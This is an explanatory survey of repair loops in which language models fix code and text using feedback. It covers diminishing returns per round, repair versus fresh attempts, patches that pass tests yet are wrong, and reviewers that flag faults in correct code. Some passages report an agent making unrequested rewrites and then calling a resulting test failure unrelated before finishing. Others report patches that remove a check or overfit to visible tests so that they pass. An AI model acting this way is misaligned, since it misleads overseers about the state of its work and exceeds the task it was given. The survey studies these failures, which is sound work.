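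In one of their examples, the model had to play an adviser on part-time business ideas and decline any other question. A user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered and received feedback that it should have declined. Over its next four attempts, it kept answering and changed only the business it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to painting commissions. Given the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

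Correct feedback can also be too vague to act on. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), models edited the code behind technical diagrams using another model's comments on the resulting image. Some accurate comments still led to bad edits because they were imprecise or gave no guidance on what to change.

Harder tasks leave more room than word counting does for repairs to fail despite good feedback. On the specialist tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the 30 cases at first and only half within five attempts, even though its feedback drew on the grading criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 got their near-perfect scores on tasks where every violation has a precise description and a model can see directly how to fix it.

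## How much does each further round gain when compilers and tests do the checking?

Loops that repair code usually gain less with each round. When a compiler or a test suite does the checking, the first two rounds often bring most of the gain, and rounds after the fourth add little. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, became better at correcting word counts from one round to the next. A program that passes its tests only after repair is more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first attempt.

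### The gain from each round

Kiecker and colleagues measured the gains by allowing existing tools up to ten repairs per task. They ran four research tools and a plain chat baseline, each with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini. One tool, OpenCodeInterpreter, ran in two versions, with and without the tests in its first prompt. The table shows the relative increase in the share of completed tasks from one round to the next, averaged over the three models. A rise from 10% of tasks to 12% counts as 20%.

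| Tool | Task | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, with tests | Writing code | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
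| OpenCodeInterpreter, without tests | Writing code | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The 871% gain means that at least one model started with at most about 10% of its tasks complete. The tasks were short programming exercises, and a model that hasn't seen the tests may not know what name the tests use for its function. Many of these first repairs may have done little more than correct a name.

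In five of the six setups, all the rounds after round 3 together added less than 5%. The exception was plain chat, where rounds 4 to 10 raised completions by about 26%. We got that figure by multiplying the average gains together, which is only approximate. Stopping after round 3 would have lost about a fifth of the tasks that plain chat eventually completed.

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the workflow affects the shape of the curve more than the model does. Within each tool, the three models' curves had similar shapes, and the gaps between them narrowed. In code translation, Qwen3.5 began near 30% and Gemma 4 near 85%, yet both leveled off at about the same point. However, most of the tools ran on different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the differences between tools. The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter allow a better comparison, because only the first prompt differed.

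The wording of the repair prompt can matter too. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), two rounds of repair raised Llama 3.3 70B's pass rate by 12.2 percentage points when the prompt told the model to work out the cause of the error first, and by 6.7 points when it only gave the error and asked for a corrected function. Some of this gap is probably noise, since the two runs used the same initial prompt but had first-attempt pass rates of 84.1% and 81.1%.

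Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run, so the small differences in the later rounds may be noise. They also tested only low-cost models, and stronger models may need fewer rounds on tasks like these.

### Why the curve flattens

The curve can flatten even if the model stays equally good at repair. A loop that fixes a third of the failing programs in every round fixes fewer each time because fewer are still failing.

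Arimbur's main experiment shows how much of the flattening this explains. Seven models each tried the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and had up to four rounds to repair their failures. The repair rate for each round combines the results of all seven models.

| Round | Still failing before it | Repaired | Repair rate | Repairs if the first rate had held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
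| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% | 78 |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% | 51 |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% | 34 |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% | 22 |

Rounds 2 to 4 repaired 41 programs. At a constant repair rate, they would have repaired more than 100, so the rate itself must have fallen.

One likely reason is that the models fix the easy faults first. They eventually repaired about 77% of errors involving undefined names and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of failed assertions, in which the program runs but gives the wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the name to fix, whereas after a failed assertion the model has to find the faulty logic itself. A few first-round repairs were also easy because Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers included reasoning text that sometimes interfered with extracting the code, which lowered its first-draft scores.

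Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Effectiveness after t debugging attempts is E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the effectiveness of the first draft and λ is the rate of decline. It halves every ln 2/λ attempts, which is about 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46) and about 0.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33).

The curve fits 13 of the 18 models very well, but each fit rests on at most six points. It fits three models poorly, including a version of GPT-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too few points to fit. Even a good fit doesn't show what causes the decline, because such a curve could appear just because the remaining problems are increasingly difficult.

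Another possible explanation is that a model keeps rewriting nearly the same program because it can see its failed attempt. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested this on small models, which had up to eight more attempts at each Python exercise they failed. There were four conditions:

- The model received the original prompt again, with no mention of the failure.
- It also saw its failed code and a notice that the code was wrong.
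- It saw the failed code and the actual test output.
- It saw the code and the output, and had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting.

When the models saw their own code, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the original prompt.

The gains shrank in all four conditions. A blind attempt has the same chance of success on a given exercise every time, because the model has no record of earlier attempts. The curve for blind attempts can therefore flatten only because the easier exercises are solved first. So the difficulty of the remaining exercises is enough to flatten a curve, though repetition makes the result worse for some models. Similarly, in the word-count experiments, deleting the history led to many new drafts but few extra successes.

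### Another repair or a fresh attempt?

Extra attempts help even without feedback, so comparing a loop with a single draft exaggerates the benefit of feedback. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues made a fairer comparison between repair and independent sampling, using similar amounts of computing for each. According to Verma's summary, repair was often no better than sampling. Arimbur adds that GPT-4 benefited substantially, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

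Verma's results show how much the comparison matters. The table gives the percentage of exercises that each of three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had solved after eight retries.

| Model size | First draft | Original prompt again | Own code and failure notice | Own code and test output | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
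| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, repair with real test output gained 12.2 points over the first draft, while asking the original question again gained 18.3 points and used about half as many output tokens. The test output had no measurable benefit over a bare notice that the code was wrong.

Once models reached 7 billion parameters, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Verma found the same pattern in two DeepSeek-Coder models. Seeing their own failed code lowered the weaker model's score by 13.8 points and the stronger model's by 4.5, plausibly because a better model's failed program is a better starting point for a repair.

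Arimbur's comparison gives a similar result for larger models. With five attempts in total, Llama 3.1 8B solved 76.8% of the HumanEval problems by repair and 79.9% by fresh attempts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% by repair and 90.9% by fresh attempts, and repair used less than half as many tokens. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the fresh attempts used random sampling and the repairs did not.

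A loop can also combine the two methods. Adnan and Kuhn cleared the conversation partway through and had the model start again from the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. They tried two restart points on each of nine models, and 16 of the 18 results beat uninterrupted repair, although a few only by about one problem.

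Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared independent attempts at a problem with a coding agent that could run and debug its programs. They used 216 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and allowed up to $2 or 50 model calls per problem. The independent attempts solved more problems than the agent, both at equal cost and with an equal number of calls. This was also true with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The agent still solved fewer problems when its budget was split among three separate runs.

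They also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the best method for a large budget is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p)/c

Suppose a single attempt costs $0.04 and succeeds 10% of the time, while an agent run costs $0.48 and succeeds 60% of the time. The single attempt scores about 2.6 and the agent run about 1.9. For the price of one agent run, a user could buy 12 single attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

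The 72% is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The site's official judge did that in this experiment, but most software projects have no checker that good. The problems were also self-contained, whereas an agent repairing a large program must first find the relevant files. If none of its 12 attempts looks at those files, all of them could fail.

### What passing the tests proves

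A test suite covers only some inputs, so researchers distinguish plausible patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones, which do what the developers intended. Most of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality, and newer patches sometimes fail in a similar way.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. A geometry library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off. The AI-written patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but the library then also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

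The benchmark ran only the test files that developers had changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the patches that had passed now failed. After generating further tests and inspecting a sample by hand, they estimated that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong.

A later study with stronger tests, *SWE-ABS* (2026), found more faulty patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues had language models write incorrect patches that passed the original tests, then added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the benchmark's top 30 agents, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a numeric password.

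Some rejected patches may be acceptable, because tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. Yu and colleagues tried to find and loosen such tests, but they relied partly on language models to decide which patches were equivalent.

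Human inspection gives an even higher estimate for another benchmark. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 812 patches that GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for bugs in Java projects. They judged 72.7% of the patches faulty, and 16.38% of the faulty ones had passed every test. This implies that about three in ten passing patches were faulty (about 97, alongside 222 good ones). In one case, copying an empty time series caused an error, and Claude added a special case for empty series without fixing the underlying copying method.

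Cai and colleagues compared each patch with the developer's own fix, a demanding standard, and each patch was a single attempt without a repair loop. There is some disagreement about how serious the problem is. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites research suggesting that it may matter less than people once assumed, and uses passing tests as its main measure of success.

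A patch that passes the tests may still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing their source, and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had adopted. Some of their objections concerned style, so the rejection rate is not an error rate. The agents had no chance to respond to the reviews.

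### Passing after a repair

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a loop repairs code against imperfect tests. New bug reports rarely come with a test, so a model wrote one for each of 449 issues. Hidden tests written by the developers then showed whether the code was right.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first drafts passed the model's tests, and 50 of those (22%) were wrong. After up to 15 rounds of repair each, 22 of the 220 drafts that had failed also passed, and 14 of those (64%) were wrong. GPT-4o's results were similar, with 13 of 22 repaired drafts wrong.

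We should expect code that passes to be wrong more often on hard tasks. Suppose that on an easy task, each attempt has a 30% chance of producing correct code and a 3% chance of producing wrong code that passes. About one pass in 11 is then wrong. If a hard task has the same 3% chance of a wrong pass but only a 3% chance of correct code, half of all passes are wrong. Repair loops spend most of their rounds on hard tasks, and each round gives wrong code another chance to pass.

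A model can also fit its code too closely to a test it can see. Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and told Claude only whether the code had passed. Fewer repairs passed, but 13 of the 18 that did were wrong, so hiding the test did not solve the problem.

Better tests helped much more. When the loop could use the developers' hidden tests, only 5.8% of the patches that passed them broke something else. Functional tests can still miss other damage, such as security flaws.

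### Scores that cannot fall

Most of these studies report the share of tasks solved in or before a given round. Verma, for example, counts an exercise as solved after k retries if any attempt up to that point passed. This score can never go down. Suppose six of ten programs pass after round 1, and round 2 repairs one program and breaks two. Only five programs now pass, but the score rises to seven out of ten.

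A best-so-far score accurately measures how many programs pass the tests if the loop stops as soon as a program passes and keeps that version. It can be misleading if the loop continues after a pass. In Javaji and colleagues' coding runs, the model kept revising whether or not the program had passed, and pass rates often fell nearly to zero, a decline that a best-so-far score would not have shown.

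The score also leaves out cases where the loop makes a correct program wrong and the tests don't detect it. Of the 22 repairs by Claude that passed in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, eight were correct according to the hidden tests. One of the eight had already been correct before the loop changed it. In two other cases, the first draft was correct but failed the model's own test, so the loop changed it, and the final version was wrong. The net gain was therefore five correct programs, not eight. Ahmed and colleagues could detect this only because they also ran the hidden tests on the first drafts.

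## What happens when a model is asked to find faults in correct work?

Language models asked to find faults often report them in correct work. In a repair loop, each report leads to an edit, and any edit can break something. A loop that repeats until the reviewer finds no issues may therefore damage a correct program or never end. Requiring proof of a fault before each edit prevents much of this harm but leaves many real faults unrepaired.

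### How an invented fault causes damage

Suppose the town office gives a model the correct 15-word notice, "Mill Street has no water from 9 a.m. Monday; the town will provide bottled water", and asks what is wrong with it. The model may give the reasonable-sounding reply that the notice omits when the water will come back on. But the office never asked for that time to be included, and the model doesn't have it. A repairer that acts on the comment has to make up a time, and adding it puts the notice over the word limit.

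Let f be the probability that a reviewer reports a fault in a correct output, and b the probability that the resulting edit breaks it. Each review then has three possible results. The reviewer finds nothing and the loop ends (1 − f), the edit breaks the output (fb), or the edit does no harm and another review follows. Harmless edits only postpone the outcome, so the chance that a correct output gets through without ever breaking is

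(1 − f) / (1 − f + fb)

Suppose a loop edits each correct output until the reviewer accepts it, and one needless edit in ten does damage. About 97% of correct outputs come through intact if the reviewer wrongly rejects 26% of them, but only 79% do if it rejects 73%. Both rejection rates come from GPT-4o judging the same programs under different prompts.

### How often models reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. The models had to judge whether a program met the task description by reading the code, without running it. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for corrected code as well if the answer was no. The table shows how many of the correct HumanEval programs each model rejected.

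| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

The third prompt is closest to what a repair loop does, and it made all five models reject more correct programs than the yes-or-no prompt did. On a larger set of tasks, asking GPT-4o for an explanation cut the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to zero. But GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs when asked for both an explanation and a fix, compared with 184 under the yes-or-no prompt.

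Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of these mistaken rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48% the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without naming an input that would give a wrong result. In 14% it faulted the program for missing a requirement that the task didn't contain, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary (such as < where the code needed ≤), and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would probably not help much.

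Some rejections may have been justified. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found a few cases in which a model correctly rejected a program whose bug the tests had missed. But hidden bugs can't explain why GPT-4o's rejection rate nearly tripled when only the prompt changed.

### What happens when the fixing continues

In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked models to fix bugs in programs over many rounds, though some of the programs were already correct. They used 40 C++ submissions to each of 20 programming-contest problems. In every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Qwen2.5 7B received the current program and a request to fix its bugs, but no problem statement, test results or earlier versions. The researchers checked which versions were correct by running about 23 hidden tests per problem.

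The models either rewrote the whole file or replaced a single block of code to fix the most important bug. The table gives the repair rate r and damage rate d per round when the models always chose the most likely next word. Programs that started correct also have a repair rate, because a loop can break a program and later repair it.

| Model and type of edit | r, correct start | d, correct start | r, incorrect start | d, incorrect start |
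|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, one block | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, one block | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

Damage exceeded repair in every case except Gemini's whole-file edits to programs that started out incorrect. That exception could be chance, because the gap between repair and damage is less than twice its standard error. If the rates held, under the two-rate model Gemini's block edits would eventually leave about 17% of the initially correct programs correct.

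With random sampling, damage rates were higher than repair rates in all eight comparisons. The whole-file rates were all below 2%, perhaps partly because of how the researchers counted. Sampled runs could last 100 rounds, and rounds that changed nothing lowered the averages, while the other runs stopped as soon as an earlier version reappeared. Block edits still had damage rates of 19% to 39%.

Block edits also produced more and longer cycles. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final program was correct depended only on when the loop stopped. In one example, Gemini kept switching a length calculation between l − k and l − k + 1. Each time, it criticized the formula that was not in the program, then inserted that formula. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that rewriting a whole file lets a model keep the logic consistent, whereas a block edit may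 need a second edit elsewhere to compensate.

Some block-edit runs settled while the model was still attempting edits. They ended because the model replaced a piece of code with an identical copy or tried to replace code that wasn't in the file.

These conditions make reviewing very difficult. Without the problem statement, a model has to guess what a program is for and can mistake an unusual requirement for a bug. Both models are also small. But Jin and Chen's reviewers had full task descriptions and still rejected many correct programs.

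### Making a reviewer less suspicious

Wang-Lin and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it works, to make Qwen less suspicious when reviewing code. They calculated the average difference between Qwen's activity on programs it confidently considered buggy and its activity on programs it confidently considered clean. This gave them a "buggy code" direction that they could add to or subtract from the model's activity.

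Subtracting it stopped all edits, so every correct program stayed correct and no incorrect program got fixed. Adding it slightly increased the number of rounds, but the model often tried to replace code that wasn't in the program, which ended the loop.

The direction tracks the model's assessment of whether a program has a bug, which can be wrong. With the direction subtracted, Qwen approved a program that printed "Hello, Word!" instead of "Hello, World!". With it added, Qwen wrote that a working version "is correct and contains a bug".

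Requiring several checks to agree has a similar drawback. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters checked and revised their own answers to mathematics, science and commonsense questions. The researchers tried four rules for when to revise.

| Revise if an error is reported by | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
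|---|---|---|
| A single check | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine checks | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine checks | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine checks | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The columns are shares of different groups, so they don't directly show whether accuracy rose or fell. With a single check, revision lowers accuracy if more than about 36% of the answers were right at first. Requiring nine checks to agree moves that threshold only to about 37%, because it nearly halved both the damage to right answers and the repairs to wrong ones.

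How a run ended was more informative about the effect of revision than how many checks agreed. When the model eventually accepted its answer, revision had broken 2.5% of the right answers and fixed 6.4% of the wrong ones. When the model reported an error but couldn't find the faulty step, revision had broken 51.3% and fixed 2.0%. In runs that reached the retry cap, it had broken 77.4% and fixed 5.4%. Restoring the first answer in those last two cases gave a net gain at nearly every round, which suggests that a reported error the model can't locate is a poor reason to change an answer.

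### When the complaint is fair but the edit goes too far

A reviewer can also cause damage without inventing faults. In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the AI company Imbue describes its experiment in which one agent wrote a fix, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. Review left the score unchanged in more than 70% of trials, and the average score did not change significantly.

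To measure the damage to correct work, Imbue took 15 patches that already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them. Six of these complaints were about missing tests, and the other two concerned real errors or possible edge cases. After the third agent responded, one of the 15 patches no longer passed. With so few patches, the true rate of breaking correct patches could be from under 1% to about 32%.

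In another of Imbue's cases, Claude Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how a web browser reads colors, and the reviewer asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding code. A test then failed, and Sonnet said the failure was unrelated to its changes and finished the job.

Longer reviews led to more of this behavior. Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it received the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it received a summary, while Opus changed 11 and 9. On one task, the full reasoning led Sonnet to restructure eight files, and the number of passing tests fell from 16 to 8 out of 17. With the summary, Sonnet changed four lines of source code and the number of passing tests stayed the same.

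Sonnet produced severe regressions when told to fix the issues identified, but not when told to address an issue only if confident or to skip anything it couldn't fix safely. Changing the instruction made little difference to Opus.

Reviewers who agree on a fault can still disagree about the remedy. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a single run by a company that sells security software. An agent built a confirmation step for changing a user's email address but left open an older route that skipped it. Several reviewers flagged the problem. One recommended rejecting requests to change the email by that route, another recommended removing the address from those requests, and a third recommended ignoring the address.

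The first repair rejected every request that contained an email address, which broke programs that routinely sent the whole user record. The next repair fixed that problem, and four reviewers then reported the original flaw again. The run had one blocking complaint after the first review and seven after the third round. The company says that most of its runs converge but gives no figures, so this case shows only that the failure is possible.

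### Do stronger models invent fewer faults?

The evidence on stronger models is mixed, and much of it is indirect. In *SIRIS* (2026), 13 models judged whether recommendations based on a faulty simulation still held, then reviewed their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and made 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 new errors, a net gain of two.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models review 265 code changes that had introduced security flaws, and then the same changes with those flaws repaired. If the models had mainly been reporting the known flaws, the number of complaints should have dropped sharply after the repairs. It fell by only 4% to 31% for seven models and rose by 11% for MiniMax M3. Some of the remaining complaints may have been about other real flaws, so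 the results don't give a false alarm rate. But they suggest that a loop that stops only when the model reports no flaws could run for a long time.

Wrong diagnoses are another problem for a repair loop. In 68% of the cases where a model missed the known flaw, it reported a different fault in a file that contained the flaw. A repairer that acted on the report would edit that file to fix something other than the known flaw.

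Models are getting better at finding real bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of known bugs identified in a reviewer's top five comments rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, five months later. But the benchmark doesn't count invented bugs, and a reviewer can find more real bugs just by flagging more problems.

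Some large models instead tend to change almost nothing. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports an exploratory test in which Hy3 re-checked its answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems. Its score rose by 8 percentage points, but only because more of its answers were in a format the scoring program could read the second time. It changed none of the answers that the program could read both times. In a loop, such a model would do little damage but also make few repairs.

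### Requiring proof before an edit

The main reply to these results is that a complaint alone shouldn't trigger an edit. The reviewer should first have to demonstrate the fault, for example with an input that makes the program fail.

*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 192 bug reports about large programs such as Firefox and SQLite, half of them real and half false. For each report, an agent had to produce something that triggered the bug or conclude that it couldn't. The researchers used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each on its own and as part of their system, AnyPoC.

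| Agent | False reports rejected, out of 96 | Real bugs demonstrated, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 4 | 43 |
| Claude Code in AnyPoC | 82 | 62 |
| Codex alone | 14 | 47 |
| Codex in AnyPoC | 92 | 61 |

Asking for proof was not enough, because the agents working alone nearly always produced some supposed demonstration, such as a small program that imitated the software without running it. AnyPoC divides the job among three agents. The first checks the facts in the report, and the second writes and runs a demonstration. The third repeats the demonstration in a fresh copy of the software, without seeing the second agent's reasoning, and relies only on its own result. This roughly doubled the cost, to about $5 per report with Claude Code.

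The comparison somewhat favors AnyPoC, because Zhao and colleagues took half the false reports from those it had already rejected. But the result holds up on the other half, which came from the software projects' public bug trackers. AnyPoC rejected 40 of those 48 false reports with Claude Code and 47 with Codex. However, it demonstrated only 24 of the 48 real bugs with Claude Code and 26 with Codex. A loop that required this kind of proof would make far fewer needless edits but leave about half of such bugs in place.

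Reviewers' verdicts need testing even when they are unanimous. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a field study by one researcher, ten reviewing agents all confirmed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that would have helped attackers decrypt messages. One test showed that the flaw didn't exist. The agents had all made the same wrong assumption about what happens to an altered message. In another project, agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file, until another agent found a way to do it with 4.8 KB.

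A failing test doesn't prove that the code is wrong either, because the test itself may be wrong. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that writes tests meant to fail when a code change contains a bug. After filtering out likely false alarms, the researchers reported 41 suspected bugs to engineers, who confirmed eight. Four of those would have caused serious failures, so the system was useful to the engineers. But a loop that automatically repaired all 41 would have made many unnecessary edits.

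In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the quality of the evidence given to a reviewer mattered more than the reviewer's strength. Six older or smaller models judged patches written by GPT-5.4. When given a well-organized but unchecked summary of possible omissions, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the faulty patches in a small development set but also rejected 86% of the good ones. When given the results of the official tests, GPT-4.1 and one other model judged all 122 patches in the main set correctly.

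Official tests rarely exist for new work, so Guo and colleagues also tried tests written by a model. They kept a test only if it failed on the original code, which showed that it was sensitive to something the patch was supposed to change. This version of the check caught 76% of the faulty patches but still rejected 66% of the good ones. Most of those false rejections occurred when the automatic checks were inconclusive and the reviewer had to decide alone. If the loop had required proof before every edit, it would have left all patches with inconclusive checks unchanged, including any faulty ones.

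When a model rejects a program, Jin and Chen's filter runs both the original and the model's proposed fix. If the original passes the tests and the fix changes nothing or makes things worse, the filter reverses the rejection. On HumanEval, this reduced the average share of correct programs rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, while the share of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted rose from zero to 1.8%. Part of the gain is built in, because the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which correct programs should pass.

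Prose usually can't be tested by running it. Jin and Chen suggest, without testing the idea, that a reviewer should have to cite the exact requirement the work violates and give a concrete example of the failure. The first part of that rule would work for the Mill Street notice. No requirement mentions when the water comes back on, so the loop would discard the complaint and leave the notice unchanged.

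## How often does fixing one violation create another?

In recent studies, about 5% to 25% of models' repair rounds broke something that had been working. Much of that range arises because researchers define a regression differently. Programmers also break things when they fix bugs, and the rate at which they do so is a rough standard for comparison.

### How often programmers' fixes go wrong

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues examined fixes for bugs that had reached users of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were wrong. Fixes for concurrency bugs, which involve several parts of a program running at once, were wrong 39% of the time. Unfamiliarity with the code may have contributed, since 27% of the wrong fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files involved.

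A wrong fix may leave the old bug in place or create a new one, but either way someone has to write another. If each fix leads to k further fixes on average, with k below 1, a single bug takes this many in total:

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 1.25 fixes per bug at k = 0.2, which is near the middle of Yin and colleagues' range. It rises to 2 at k = 0.5 and grows without limit as k approaches 1.

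Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, traced 1,542 code changes that fixed regressions and found that 60 of them (about 4%) caused another regression. One change stopped a crash on some Intel graphics chips but made Linux misjudge the available graphics memory on another chip. The fix for that caused a third bug. The graphics driver's main developer, Daniel Vetter, had hoped to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The whole episode took 290 days.

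The 4% is much lower than Yin and colleagues' figure partly because it leaves out fixes that simply failed. It also counts only damage that someone reported and the researchers could trace to a particular fix.

### Two ways to count a regression

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos measured regressions in each round of repair. Two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, wrote configuration files for cloud services. A security scanner tested each file, and the model had up to five rounds to repair it. The study covers 5,968 runs and tracks 30 security checks.

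One check can apply to several parts of a file, which makes a regression hard to define. Suppose a file sets up two storage buckets and a check requires encryption. Under the broad definition, there is a regression if the check passed for at least one bucket before the repair and failed for at least one afterward. Under the strict definition, the check must have passed for every bucket before and failed for every bucket afterward.

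| Before the repair | After the repair | Broad definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both encrypted | Neither encrypted | Regression | Regression |
| Both encrypted | One encrypted | Regression | None |
| One encrypted | Neither encrypted | Regression | None |
| One encrypted | The same one encrypted | Regression | None |

The choice of definition changes the results by a factor of four or more.

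| | Broad | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one regression | 13.8% | 3.3% |
| Rounds with at least one regression | 24.8% | 5.2% |

Agyekum and Santos consider 3.3% the defensible figure and attribute most of the gap to measurement artifacts. That probably goes too far. If one of two buckets loses its encryption, the file has become less secure, but the strict definition doesn't count this as a regression. The broad definition, however, can count a regression when nothing has changed, as in the last row of the first table. The true rate is probably between the two, and finding it would require separate results for each bucket.

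Both figures for runs are also low because they include runs in which a regression could not be detected. Only 4,440 rounds had scanner results from both before and after the repair, so at least 1,528 of the 5,968 runs had no such round. Excluding those runs would raise the broad figure to at least 18.5%.

Changing the definition can even eliminate a large difference between models. When the models also received relevant security documentation, Mistral had regressions in 33% to 41% of runs under the broad definition and Gemini in 2% to 5%. Under the strict definition, neither had any.

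### Regressions that come and go

Of the 2,639 regressions under the broad definition, 36.6% disappeared later in the same run, usually in the next round. A single regression is therefore a poor reason to stop a loop. But the other 63.4% remained when the run ended, so a builder can't count on later rounds to fix them.

Agyekum and Santos also report that checks oscillated in 28.5% of runs, meaning that a check passed, failed and passed again, "or vice versa". Both patterns include a change from pass to fail, so every run with an oscillating check should also contain a regression. Yet only 13.8% of runs contain one, even under the broad definition. The regression count uses only consecutive rounds, while the oscillation count may have skipped over rounds without scanner results, such as those where the file had a syntax error. The paper does not explain the mismatch between the two figures,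 so the 28.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often these loops cycle.

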